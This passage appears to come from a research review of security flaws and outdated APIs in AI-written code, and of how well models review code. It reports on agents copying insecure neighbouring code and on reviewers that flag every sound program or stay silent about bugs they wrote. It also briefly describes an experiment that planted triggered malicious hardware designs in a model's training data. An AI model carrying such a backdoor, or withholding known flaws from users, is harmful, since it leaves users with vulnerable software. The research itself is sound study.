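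Many of the chosen versions didn't work. With comments, between 19.7% and 63.2% of the programs passed a check that their packages installed and that the code was compatible with them. Some older packages failed to install because they needed the `distutils` module, which was removed in Python 3.12, the version used in the test. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that general instructions to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying versions from an outside source substantially reduced both the vulnerabilities and the failures.

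### Deprecated calls that still work

Neither of these 2026 studies measured how often a frontier model calls a deprecated function that still works. The closest figures come from Wang and colleagues, who tested older models, and Liu and colleagues, who tested small ones. Newer models probably call deprecated functions less often, since they name functions that have changed much more reliably, but any figure for the improvement would be a guess.

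Benchmarks that run generated code don't measure how often models call deprecated functions on their own. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces VersionExec, which tests generated programs with both older and newer library versions. This catches missing functions and changed arguments, but not deprecated functions that still work. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tests models that are given updated information about a library in the prompt. It measures separately how often they adopt the new function and how often the resulting code runs, and checks whether the old function is still in the code. It doesn't measure what models write without that information.

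Coding agents can look up documentation and run their code, so they should catch some of these errors. If a program calls a function that PyTorch has removed, it crashes and the agent can correct it. A deprecated function that still works causes at most a warning. Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent looks something up only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, so it has no reason to look up a familiar function that runs. They did not test any agents.

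Searching the web doesn't guarantee the right answer either. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a benchmark of Python tasks for specific library versions, describes a task that the coding assistant Zencoder failed even though it could search the web. The task was to compute a Bessel function, which newer versions of PyTorch provide as `torch.special.i0`, while projects on older versions need the one in SciPy. This single case doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes.

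## Do the flaws come from the training data or from the code in front of the model?

Both contribute, but the evidence for the surrounding code is much stronger. A researcher can change the files a model reads and run it again, whereas testing the training data means training a model at least twice. When researchers varied the surrounding code, coding agents from 2026 wrote safe code far less often when similar code in the project was unsafe. Direct tests of the training data have mostly used small models or measured something other than security.

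### Changing the training data

To test whether flawed examples cause flawed output, a researcher would train the same model on two corpora that differ only in the flawed code, then compare the code the two versions write. Everything else has to match, including the architecture, the prompts and the method of sampling tokens. Removing flawed files shortens the corpus, so the researcher would replace them with sound code. If the model trained on the clean corpus produced fewer flaws, the flawed examples would be the likely cause.

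Xia and Alalfi (2025) tried a small version of this in *Taught by the Flawed*. They ran the static analyser Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of documented functions from GitHub. Bandit flagged 6,965 (6%) for problems such as MD5 hashes, passwords written into the code and SQL queries built by joining strings. Xia and Alalfi then took two copies of CodeT5, an older code model whose size they don't give, and trained one further on all the functions and the other on only the 106,846 Bandit hadn't flagged.

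They tested both models on five short descriptions of functions that programmers often write insecurely, such as running a shell command. Each model gave the same answer on all three attempts at a task, so the comparison rests on five programs per model. On three of the tasks, neither model wrote a useful program. Asked to run a shell command, for example, the model trained on all the functions wrote dozens of repeated checks and never ran a command. On a fourth task, both models loaded data from a file safely. The models differed only on the fifth, which was to check whether a user exists in a database. The model trained on all the functions pasted the user name into the SQL query, while the model trained on the filtered ones used a placeholder but repeated the same condition many times. Both programs needed repairs before they could run.

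The abstract reports that filtering led to fewer security issues, but Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak in the body of the paper. A difference in one SQL query could be due to chance variation between two training runs. An experiment needs about 350 programs per model to reliably distinguish a flaw rate of 40% from one of 30%. Both copies of CodeT5 had also learned from public code before this experiment, so the filter removed flaws only from the last stage of training. And because the experiment used Bandit both to select the training functions and to help grade the answers, flaws that Bandit cannot detect may have stayed in the data and gone unnoticed in the output.

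Other researchers have run better-controlled experiments, but mostly on other defects. He and colleagues describe an experiment that removed only code that fails to compile and kept the architecture, the number of tokens and the rest of the data fixed. The resulting model wrote correct programs more often. In another experiment, removing syntax errors cut the share of invalid programs slightly, from 7.13% to 6.68%.

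Ten of the 114 papers in the review link vulnerable training examples to vulnerable output. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers planted malicious hardware designs containing a trigger in a model's training data, and the model reproduced the planted content when the trigger appeared. This shows that training examples can carry a specific flaw into the output. Ordinary flaws are harder to trace because no trigger marks them and the corpus usually also contains safe answers to the same problem. In another study in the review, a hand-checked set of security fixes led to more secure and more correct code than an unchecked set about 19 times as large.

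Flaw rates can also change without any change to the code in the training data. In the survey *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained two open models on 2,000 online comments, either ordinary or toxic, and then had them write short Python programs. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the combined rate of warnings from two analysers rose from 14.4% to about 15% after training on ordinary comments and to 18–20% after training on toxic ones.

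Most of the rise after toxic comments came from Pylint, a general code checker. Bandit, which checks only for security problems, flagged 1.2% at first and 2.7% after eight passes over either ordinary or toxic comments. After sixteen passes over the toxic comments, it flagged 1.4%. The toxic comments did little extra harm to security as measured by Bandit. Still, if comments containing no code can raise the rate at all, we can't conclude from a model's less secure code that its training data contained more vulnerable code.

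### Known bugs and shared mistakes

An easier approach uses vulnerabilities that programmers have already fixed. The project's history keeps the code from before and after each fix, so a researcher can give a model the code that precedes the repaired lines and record whether it writes the vulnerable or the fixed version. A review by He and colleagues reports that Copilot reproduced vulnerable patterns more often than fixed ones in comparisons of prompts, but the review gives no rates.

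One would expect this if a corpus holds many old copies of a file and few patched ones. But the surrounding lines could produce the same result, because the person who made the mistake also wrote them, and they may lead naturally to the vulnerable version. The vulnerable version is also often shorter, since many fixes add a check. Testing the model only on bugs in code written after its training cutoff could separate these explanations. The model could not have seen those lines, so if it still favored the vulnerable version, it would have to be following a general pattern it learned or the code in the prompt.

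Another common argument, which Ghanem makes about C programs, is that models from different companies make similar mistakes because they share training data. But models in such a study also share the pitfalls of the programming language, the prompts and the analyser that grades them. Java's ECB default, for instance, could lead two models to the same mistake even if they had learned from none of the same files. People also make many of these mistakes independently, often because the unsafe version is the easiest to write.

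Agreement between models is stronger evidence that they learned a pattern from training data when the detail they agree on is arbitrary. For example, ten models shared a preference for version 2.31.0 of the Requests library. Nothing in the tasks favours that version, so the models probably picked it up from the same public code. A missing null check is much weaker evidence, because a model can leave one out without having seen an example. Even the shared version number shows only a correlation, and proof would again need models trained on different data.

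### Web applications with good and bad neighbours

The effect of context is easier to test because the model stays the same. If an agent gets the same task twice and only the code around it differs, any systematic difference in the output comes from that code. Sun and colleagues ran two experiments this way.

For the first, they asked agents to add a new web application to a folder of services. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications from AutoBaxBench, each written in four programming frameworks. In one version of each task, the folder held no other applications. In the others, it held up to five finished applications that the new one didn't need, and these were either secure or insecure. Each finished application shared at least one possible weakness class with the new one, such as SQL injection, cross-site scripting or badly stored passwords.

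Language models wrote the neighbours, and the researchers then made sure that each one worked. The researchers wrote patches by hand for each weakness class and framework, used a coding agent to adapt them to the other applications, and checked every change. Each neighbour was secure with the patches and insecure without them. Both versions worked correctly, so an agent running ordinary tests would not notice the flaw.

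The measure was the share of new applications that worked and withstood every attack. The table shows how this share changed, in percentage points, compared with an empty folder. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the averages that Sun and colleagues report.

| Agent's model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
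| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

These effects are small. Each agent wrote three programs per task, or 288 for each version of the folder, so Claude Opus 5's loss of 2.1 points amounts to six programs, which could easily be chance. But all three agents did worst with insecure neighbours and best with secure ones. If the neighbours made no difference, one agent's three scores would fall in that order about one time in six, and all three agents' scores would about one time in 216.

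In a variant that told agents to follow the existing style, the harm from insecure neighbours and the benefit from secure ones were both greater when the folder held five applications rather than one.

### Missing pieces of real C and C++ projects

The second experiment, on 20 old memory errors in C and C++ projects, produced much larger differences. Sun and colleagues began with 1,507 memory errors from CyberGym, a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities. In 804 of these, the official fix changed only one function, and 253 of those had similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers reviewed about 50 by hand and kept 20, from FFmpeg, Ghostscript, OpenSC, libxml2 and c-blosc2.

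One of the places is in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The missing code had to build a file's path by adding a two-byte identifier to the path of the folder above. Simplified, it looks like this:

```c
// flawed: never checks that two more bytes fit
path[len++] = id >> 8;
path[len++] = id & 0xFF;

// corrected
if (len + 2 > sizeof(path)) return ERROR_TOO_LONG;
path[len++] = id >> 8;
path[len++] = id & 0xFF;
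```

The task description explained how to build the path but didn't mention the check. Another OpenSC file, which does a similar job for a different type of card, had the check in one version of the project but not in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol read the file in both cases and included the check in its own code only when the file had one.

The researchers confirmed that their edits elsewhere did not directly affect the outcome. The known input caused the crash in both versions of each project when they restored the original flawed code, but not when they applied the official fix. The difference in results must therefore come from the code the agents wrote.

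The gap between safe and unsafe examples averaged 35.4 percentage points across the five agents and ranged from 25 to 49. GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest gap, falling from 91% to 42%. The experiment had no version without similar code, because an agent cannot do these tasks without the rest of the project. It therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from safe examples helping and how much from unsafe ones hurting.

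These projects are public, so the models may have seen the code, including the official fixes, during training. GLM 5.3's reasoning mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source in half of its attempts but couldn't, because the researchers had cut off network access. Memory cannot explain the gap between the two versions, since each model had the same memory when working on both. But it may have raised the scores on both, so agents might do worse on private code.

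The effect is much larger here than for the web applications. Sun and colleagues point out that the C and C++ agents had to read the surrounding code to do the job, while reading the neighbouring applications was optional. The selection of places probably matters too, because they kept only places that had a close match elsewhere in the project, so there was always something to copy. The gap would probably be much smaller in a project where nothing resembles the new code.

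### Following the style and being careful

Programmers often want new code to match existing code and may tell an agent so. Sun and colleagues found that instructing agents to explore the project and "follow the same structure and code style" made them copy more, whether the examples were good or bad. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbouring code doubled, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between safe and unsafe surrounding code widened for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points.

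They also tried the opposite instruction: "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." In the C and C++ projects, this narrowed the gap for every agent. In the web applications with insecure neighbours, Claude Opus 5 did as well as it did in an empty folder, GLM 5.3 recovered part of its loss, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than without the instruction. All three agents also gained less from secure neighbours than when they were told to follow the style.

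Sun and colleagues conclude that the warning makes agents rely less on all existing code, without helping them pick out the unsafe parts. This limits the warning's usefulness. In a well-kept project, it may make agents benefit less from good examples, and someone who knew which parts of a project were unsafe could fix them instead. With either this warning or a general reminder about security, a gap of 11 to 32 points remained in the C and C++ projects.

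The agents seem to copy particular flaws rather than become careless in general. To test this, Sun and colleagues also gave agents neighbouring code whose flaws could not occur in the new application. This code caused only small changes, in directions that varied between agents, even when the agents were told to follow the existing style. When the neighbouring code did share a weakness class with the new application, the clearest increases were in badly protected passwords, cross-site scripting and path traversal, in which a visitor reaches files outside the permitted folder.

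### One vulnerable example in a prompt

A year earlier, Wu and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They took 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions, covering 75 weakness classes, from a dataset that also contains the repaired versions. They then prompted six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write a new function in the same programming style as an example. Each prompt contained either the vulnerable or the repaired version of one function.

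On average, 48.7% of the new functions had the flaw when the model was shown a vulnerable example, compared with 45.4% when it was shown a repaired one. The difference was not statistically significant for any model, and Wu and colleagues concluded that models resist picking up vulnerabilities from a single example.

The experiments differ in several ways that matter:

| | Sun and colleagues, web applications | Sun and colleagues, C and C++ | Wu and colleagues |
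|---|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | Up to five applications in the same folder | Similar code in the same project | One function in the prompt |
| What it writes | A new application of the same general type | Code that does a similar job | A different function for a different field |
| What counts as a flaw | An attack succeeds | A known input crashes the program | A language model says the flaw is there |
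| Gap between safe and unsafe examples | 7.8 points | 35.4 points | 3.3 points |

Wu and colleagues' main prompt asked the model to solve a different problem in a different field and not to copy the example's logic. If the example fails to check the length of a network packet and the new function converts temperatures, the flaw may have nowhere to reappear. This fits the finding that neighbours with irrelevant flaws had little effect on the agents. But this mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues report similar results with a prompt that asked for exactly the same patterns, including the example's error handling or lack of it.

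The detection method probably hid some of the effect. A language model was asked, yes or no, whether each new function contained the example's type of flaw. For some weakness classes, such as those that let an attacker exhaust a server's memory, the rate of yes answers was 100%, so a bad example could not raise it. It is also hard to believe that nearly half of the functions written after a *repaired* example really contained that example's original flaw. Testing whether the code can be attacked or crashed leaves much less room for error.

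The test was also too small to detect modest effects. With 200 functions per group, a comparison for one model could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, so it could have missed a gap as large as the 12.5 points GPT-5.6 Sol showed on the web applications. All six models wrote slightly more flawed functions after the vulnerable examples, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. The results are therefore compatible with a small effect and don't support the claim that models are immune.

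Earlier experiments had already found that examples in the prompt have some influence on the output. Pearce and colleagues changed how secure Copilot's completions were by placing a safe or vulnerable function in the prompt. Sun and colleagues also cite research in which models reproduced defects from commented-out code, and telling them to ignore that code helped only partly. Wang and colleagues compared token probabilities and found that old function names were more likely after outdated code.

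### How the two causes combine

Models write vulnerable programs even when they have no existing code to copy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet saw only a description of each AutoBaxBench task, and attacks succeeded against more than half of its working programs. Those flaws must come from what the model learned in training or from a security requirement that the description left out. Training therefore sets how likely a model is to write the safe version by default, and the code in front of it raises or lowers that likelihood.

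The same examples may affect models differently depending on their training. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time with safe examples and 42% with unsafe ones, which are odds of about 10 to 1 and 0.7 to 1, so its odds were about 14 times higher with safe examples. Suppose another model writes a familiar SQL query safely 99% of the time with safe examples, which is odds of 99 to 1. If unsafe examples also divided its odds by 14, to about 7 to 1, it would still write the safe query 88% of the time. That is a drop of 11 points, compared with 49 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has shown that examples change the odds by a constant factor, but that would explain why context has the most influence when training has left a model about equally likely to write safe or unsafe code.

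The habit of imitating nearby code probably comes from training as well. Files in the same project usually resemble each other, so a model has to follow the surrounding conventions to predict the next line well. Removing every vulnerable file from the corpus would reduce the number of unsafe patterns a model learns in training, but the model could still copy one from the project it was working on.

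This could create a loop. If an agent copies code that lacks a check and the team accepts it, the project has one more example without the check, which the next agent may copy too. Sun and colleagues warn that security could steadily decline this way, and that a single careless programmer, weak model or attacker could start the process. Their experiments cover only one round, so the loop itself is an inference.

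These figures allow a rough estimate of how the share of flawed code might change over time. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, if each new piece of code follows only the newest similar piece and nobody fixes anything, the long-run share of safe code, s, satisfies s = 0.91s + 0.42(1 − s). This gives s = 0.42/0.51, or about 82%. The flawed share would double from 9% to 18% and then stop growing.

If agents instead follow whichever pattern is most common in the project, a project that starts out mostly safe would tend to stay safe, because 91% of additions would be safe, while one that starts out mostly unsafe would tend to stay unsafe, because only 42% would be. Five neighbours had more influence than one, which suggests that the amount of existing code matters. These rates come from 20 places where a programmer had already made a mistake, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict what would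 happen in a typical project.

The loop can also pass through the training data. If the project is public, its flawed code may end up in the next training corpus and make the unsafe pattern slightly more common there. Measuring this would require knowing which public code came from models, and repositories rarely include that information.

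## Does a model recognise these flaws when asked to review the code?

Models usually recognise these flaws when asked to review the code. When reviewing their own flawed programs, they found between about two thirds and four fifths of the flaws, though they rarely mentioned such flaws unasked. These tests contained only flawed programs, so they did not measure false alarms. In other studies, some models also objected to every sound program, so a high detection rate alone is a poor guide to a reviewer's usefulness.

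### Reviewing their own programs

Blain and Noiseux wanted to know whether models write vulnerable code simply because nobody asks them to think about security. They selected programs that five models had written for an early set of 50 prompts and in which their solver had found a harmful value. They then asked each model for a security review of the selected programs it had written. Three quarters of the programs were in C, where the typical flaw is a memory request whose size can wrap round to a small number.

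| Model | Own flawed programs it called vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |
| All five | 70 of 89 (79%) |

Asking for secure code beforehand worked much less well. On the same 50 prompts, an instruction to apply security best practices and guard against integer overflow lowered the share of flawed programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

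Blain and Noiseux call this a "generation–review asymmetry" and compare the 79% with the 55.8% of programs that were flawed in their main test. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 79% is a share of flawed programs only, while the 55.8% is a share of all programs in a later, larger test with partly different models. The asymmetry is easier to see within the 89 flawed programs, since the models wrote all of them and objected to 70 when reviewing.

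The review task was easy, though. Every program was short and contained a flaw, and the paper describes no check that a review named the overflow rather than some other problem. A model that objected to every program would also have got a perfect score, as Mistral Large did.

Sun and colleagues graded more strictly and used models from 2026. Their agents had filled in missing code in C and C++ projects where similar code lacked a safety check. When the result crashed on the known input, the researchers continued the conversation in two separate copies. In one they asked, "Review the implementation you just wrote. Does it contain any bugs?" In the other they asked the agent why it had written the code that way. They read the answers by hand and counted a review as successful only if it identified the specific memory error.

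| Model | Named the bug when asked | Said it had followed similar flawed code | Warned about the bug unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

Two other agents, which did not get the follow-up questions, also gave few or no warnings about the bug. Claude Opus 5 warned about it in 5.9% of its flawed programs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

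The three models did about equally well. Each wrote 60 programs for this part of the study, and only the flawed ones were reviewed. The percentages for GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra are consistent with 33 flawed programs each, so the gap between them would be two programs.

On average the agents named 69.9% of the bugs. If self-review were the only check, about 30 of every 100 flawed programs would pass it. If nobody asked for a review, between 88 and 100 would reach the user with no warning about the bug. GPT-6 Astra's percentages fit 60 programs written, 33 flawed and 25 of those recognised, which would leave eight unrecognised. Asking for a review would then cut the share of its programs with an unnoticed bug from 55% to 13%. That is a large gain from one extra question, but it assumes that somebody repairs each bug correctly and that the agent doesn't report nonexistent bugs in the other 27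 programs.

### Tests that contain only flawed code

The experiments by Blain and Noiseux and by Sun and colleagues can't show whether a model would recognise these flaws, because the reviewers were given only flawed code and there is no false alarm rate. Sun and colleagues graded strictly, so a vague "yes" didn't count, but an agent that lists ten possible bugs for every program will often include the right one. Asking a model about bugs also suggests to it that the code has some.

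Sun and colleagues' agents also answered in the same conversation in which they had written the code, with the files they had read and their own reasoning still in the context. An agent that has just looked up the size of a buffer is well placed to notice a missing size check, but one that has just argued for a design may go on defending it. The researchers did not repeat the question in a fresh conversation, so the 70% may not apply to a reviewer that sees only the finished change.

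An older experiment did include some sound code. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents*, Gong, Gong and colleagues (2024) had four models write 484 Python programs for tasks that tend to produce a particular weakness. Using two static analysers and human readers, they judged 369 of the programs flawed and 115 sound. They then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the weakness's CWE number and definition and asked whether each program had it.

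GPT-4 answered correctly for 74.6% of the programs and GPT-3.5 for 43.6%. Because 76.2% of the programs were flawed, a reviewer that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored higher than both models. Gong and colleagues instead compare the scores with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Their counts also give rough rates of misses and false alarms. GPT-4 missed between 29% and 33% of the flawed programs and GPT-3.5 between 68% and 74%. The paper reports false positive rates of 3.1% for GPT-4 and 4.3% for GPT-3.5, but these are shares of all 484 programs, including the flawed ones, where a false alarm is impossible. As shares of the sound programs, the rates are up to 13% for GPT-4 and 18% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's miss rate is close to that of Sun and colleagues' 2026 agents, but the tasks are hardly comparable. GPT-4 only had to say whether a short Python program contained a flaw named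 in the prompt, while the agents had to find the flaws themselves.

### Repairing their own programs

Gong and colleagues also asked the two models to repair the flawed programs, again with the weakness named. Both did worst on the code they had written themselves:

| Repairing model | Fixed its own programs | Fixed the other three models' programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28 of 92 (30%) | 95 of 277 (34%) |
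| GPT-4 | 50 of 91 (55%) | 170 of 278 (61%) |

Gong and colleagues call these "blind spots" and suggest that a model keeps using the patterns it learned in training, while another model would apply different ones to the same code. The evidence for this is thin, because a difference of this size would turn up by chance about three times in ten even if GPT-4 were equally good at repairing every model's code.

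The blind spot also disappeared in the next experiment by Gong and colleagues, in which the models had up to five attempts at each program and received static analysis results after each one. GPT-4 fixed more of its own flawed programs (85.5%) than of GPT-3.5's (77.4%), while GPT-3.5 fixed 65.9% of its own and 67.6% of GPT-4's. Gong and colleagues call for tests in a broader range of scenarios before anyone relies on the blind-spot finding.

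### Detecting cryptographic misuse

The benchmarks for cryptographic misuse contain many sound programs, which makes the problem of false alarms obvious. *Beyond Static Tools* (Masood and Vargas Martin, 2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with three static analysers on two public collections of Java programs, CryptoAPI-Bench and the cryptographic part of the OWASP Benchmark.

| Detector | CryptoAPI-Bench: misuses found (of 144) | CryptoAPI-Bench: sound cases flagged (of 37) | OWASP: misuses found (of 477) | OWASP: sound cases flagged (of 498) |
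|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 141 | 37 | 477 | 498 |
| CryptoGuard | 120 | 19 | 437 | 27 |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 113 | 28 | 259 | 200 |
| Snyk Code | 93 | 30 | 477 | 498 |

GPT-4o mini flagged every sound program in both collections. It flagged all 975 OWASP programs, so its answers did not distinguish the unsafe ones from the sound ones.

Masood and Vargas Martin rank GPT-4o mini first on CryptoAPI-Bench because it had the highest F-score, 87.6%. The F-score is 2PR / (P + R), where recall (R) is the share of real misuses that a detector finds and precision (P) is the share of its reports that are right. A program that labels every input a misuse would score slightly higher, at 88.6%, because its recall would be 100% and its precision 79.6% (144 of the benchmark's 181 cases are real misuses).

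Other results from the period also fall below the score for always answering "yes". *Code Vulnerability Detection* (Sultana, Afreen and Eisty, 2024) fine-tuned four small open models to find vulnerable C and C++ functions. The best, Google's CodeGemma, reached an F-score of 58% with a recall of 87%. The data was balanced so that about half of the functions were vulnerable, which means that answering "yes" every time would score 67%.

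Masood and Vargas Martin argue that recall should count for more in security because a missed flaw does more harm than a false alarm. Weighting it more heavily raises GPT-4o mini's score on the OWASP programs from 66% to 83%, still below CryptoGuard's 92%. The argument is reasonable for a detector that ranks or selects, but not for one that flags everything, since the programmer then has to read all the code anyway.

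The paper attributes the false alarms to GPT-4o mini's tendency to recommend good practices even when nothing was wrong, and then label the program as misuse. The model made more recommendations for longer programs.

The model did have one real strength. CryptoGuard recognises the cipher name "DES" but overlooks "des", although Java accepts both. GPT-4o mini understood even this:

```java
// flawed: the replacement turns "AES" into "DES"
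Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES".replace("A", "D"));
```

It found all 29 misuses in a set of such disguised examples, but it also flagged the set's one sound program. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash passed that program but found only 23 of the 29 misuses. On random samples of 30 from the two larger collections, it flagged 5 of 7 sound programs in one and 14 of 18 in the other.

These models are from 2024, and none of the studies of cryptographic review covered here measured a 2026 model's false alarm rate. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) still summarises the earlier comparisons as showing that language models detect more kinds of misuse than static analysers but raise more false alarms. GPT-4o's accuracy as the grader in *CIPHER* doesn't give a false alarm rate either, because it combines misses and false alarms.

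### Reviewing real changes

Programmers usually propose a change to a project as a pull request, which somebody reviews before it is merged. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub now offer agents that check pull requests for vulnerabilities. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested eight frontier models on this task using SecPRBench, a set of 265 historical changes that each left a vulnerability in a project such as Firefox, V8 or OpenSSL. Nearly all of the changes had introduced the vulnerability, and seven were fixes that failed to remove it.

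The agent got the change, its commit message and the whole repository, but no project history or web access. It earned credit only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability. One case comes from Wasmtime, which runs untrusted programs in a sandbox. A change switched one function to a new way of numbering tables, but one of its callers still used the old numbering, so the program could use the wrong table. The agent had to identify this mismatch, and got no credit for flagging the same line with a warning that the number might be out of range.

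The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three in four, and the differences between them were too small to rank them. These four found about half of the vulnerabilities that few other agents caught, while the other four models found at most one in five of them. All 265 changes had been merged before anybody reported the flaw, so the set excludes flaws that human reviewers had already caught, and miss rates on everyday mistakes are probably lower.

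In 68% of the misses, the agent had reported a problem in a file that held the flaw, often in the same function, but had explained it wrongly. A looser test would have counted those reports as successes, which would raise a score of 75% to 92% (75 plus 68% of the remaining 25 points). But a programmer who acts on the wrong explanation may leave the flaw in place.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a commercial reviewer. A pull request let a user supply the identifier of a saved run, but the program never checked that the run belonged to the user's project, so one project could read another's data. The reviewer blocked the change because of an unrelated objection to how the web page displayed secrets. Fixing that would have left the original hole in place.

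Chen and colleagues compared CodeRabbit, a widely used reviewing product, with their own PRGuard on 12 real vulnerabilities. Each tool blocked 10 of the 12 changes. PRGuard named the right vulnerability, with evidence, in all ten of its blocks, and CodeRabbit did so in only four. The comparison favours PRGuard because PRGuard had discovered these vulnerabilities, but CodeRabbit's drop from ten blocks to four correctly identified vulnerabilities doesn't depend on that.

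In another part of the study, 14 pull requests lacked a required check, such as a test of who owns a record. Both tools blocked nine, but PRGuard identified three times as many of the missing checks as the other tool. Missing checks are hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

### Counting false alarms in pull requests

Yang and colleagues built a repaired version of every change, with the vulnerability removed. Their judge, Claude Opus 5.5, never credited an agent with finding the flaw in these versions. This does not show that the false alarm rate was zero, because the judge was allowed to credit a finding only if the flaw was present in the code. Yang and colleagues note that agents often wrote nearly the same finding for the repaired version as for the flawed one, so a developer would have received complaints about code that was already fixed.

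Other findings on the repaired changes are hard to grade because nobody has listed every flaw in those changes, and some of the complaints may be right. Claude Opus 5.5, which judged the reports, was also one of the eight models under test. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with it on 96.9% of the reports, but both judges come from the same company.

The software that runs the agent, often called a harness, can also affect how many vulnerabilities a model finds. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer than the same model in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing at all. Anthropic's Defending Code harness found 7.7 points more on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more findings to read.

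*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports much worse results for real pull requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an F-score of 0.847 on 100 short examples with an injected bug, but only 0.066 on 50 real pull requests, which was still the best of five models. All five found about 70% of the security flaws in the combined set, which had only 34 security examples.

The collapse on real code is hard to trust as a measure of how well the models review code. Kumar and colleagues collected pull requests that fixed bugs and marked the lines each fix removed or changed as the location of the bug. They do not mention reversing the fixes to restore the original bugs. If the models saw the fixes as submitted, the bugs they were meant to find were already gone. The real changes were also far longer, with a median of 117 lines against 5, and length alone makes a bug harder to find.

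The study also tested two of the models on an independent set of 50 real pull requests, for which people had selected 136 worthwhile review comments. This is better evidence, though it covers all kinds of problems, not just security. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched 56 of the comments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the larger model, matched 30. About two thirds of each model's findings matched none of the comments (116 of 172 for Haiku and 55 of 85 for Sonnet). Raj works for VibeOps, which makes a code review tool, and the study used that tool's instructions.

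### Misses and false alarms move together

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how often reviewers missed flawed programs and how often they flagged correct ones, using the same reviewers and programs for both. The programs were short Python functions that a model had written and that passed the tests it could see. Hidden tests then separated 110 flawed programs from a pool of correct ones, of which the study used 150. The bugs were ordinary programming errors, not security flaws. The reviewer was a model from a different company than the one that wrote the code, and it marked each finding as blocking or advisory.

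One reading caught 10.7% of the flawed programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, but they also blocked 16.0% of the correct programs. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each flawed program, eight would have caught about 60%, so the readings mostly caught the same programs again.

Changing the rules moved the rates a great deal. All of the figures in this table come from eight readings:

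| What Dong changed | Flawed programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Main reviewer, blocking findings only | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Main reviewer, any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Second reviewer, blocking findings only | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Second reviewer, any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% |
| Main reviewer on scientific code, told about the whole problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Main reviewer on scientific code, told about one step | 72.8% | 36.0% |

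The second reviewer detected almost nothing if we count only the problems it considered serious enough to block the change, but it was the better detector if we count every problem it wrote down. For scientific code, changing only how the task described the code under review nearly halved the false alarms, but some real flaws were no longer caught. In a further experiment, adding a sentence that told the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of flawed programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. The added sentence probably raised false alarms as well, though the sample was too small to be sure.

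Dong also read every apparent false alarm in two related studies, one of reported results and one of datasets. Some of the objections were right, because he had made mistakes in building the items that were supposed to be clean. CryptoAPI-Bench's sound programs, or the "correct" code in any benchmark, could contain similar mistakes, although these can hardly explain a reviewer that flags every sound program.

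The same false alarm rate does more harm when flaws are rare. Consider a hypothetical reviewer that finds 70% of flaws and wrongly flags 16% of sound code, although no study measured these two rates together. If it reads 1,000 changes in a careful project, 10 of them flawed, it flags 7 flawed changes and about 158 sound ones. Only 4% of its warnings are right, and the developers will soon stop reading them. If it reads 1,000 generated programs, 400 of them flawed as in the early Copilot tests, it flags 280 flawed programs and 96 sound ones, so about three quarters of its warnings are right.

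### Deprecated calls

None of these studies tested whether a model notices deprecated calls when it reviews code. A researcher could test this with Wang and colleagues' collection of code that calls either a deprecated function or its replacement. The test would show a model both kinds of code and count how often it objects to each.

Until somebody tests this, we can only reason from how models write code. A reviewer whose training cutoff falls before a deprecation won't flag the old call, and it may also object to the new one. If it learned PyTorch before `torch.linalg.lstsq` existed, it may report the new name as an invented function and recommend going back to `torch.lstsq`. A coding agent that followed that advice would add a deprecated call to code that didn't have one.

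For functions deprecated well before the training cutoff, recent models should do better at reviewing than at writing, because a reviewer sees the old name and needs only to recall that it is deprecated, without having to produce the new one. The right answer still depends on the project's library version. Stating the version did not help the models that Cipollone and colleagues tested choose the right function, so it may not help a model reviewing code either.

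### Why a model might know a rule and break it

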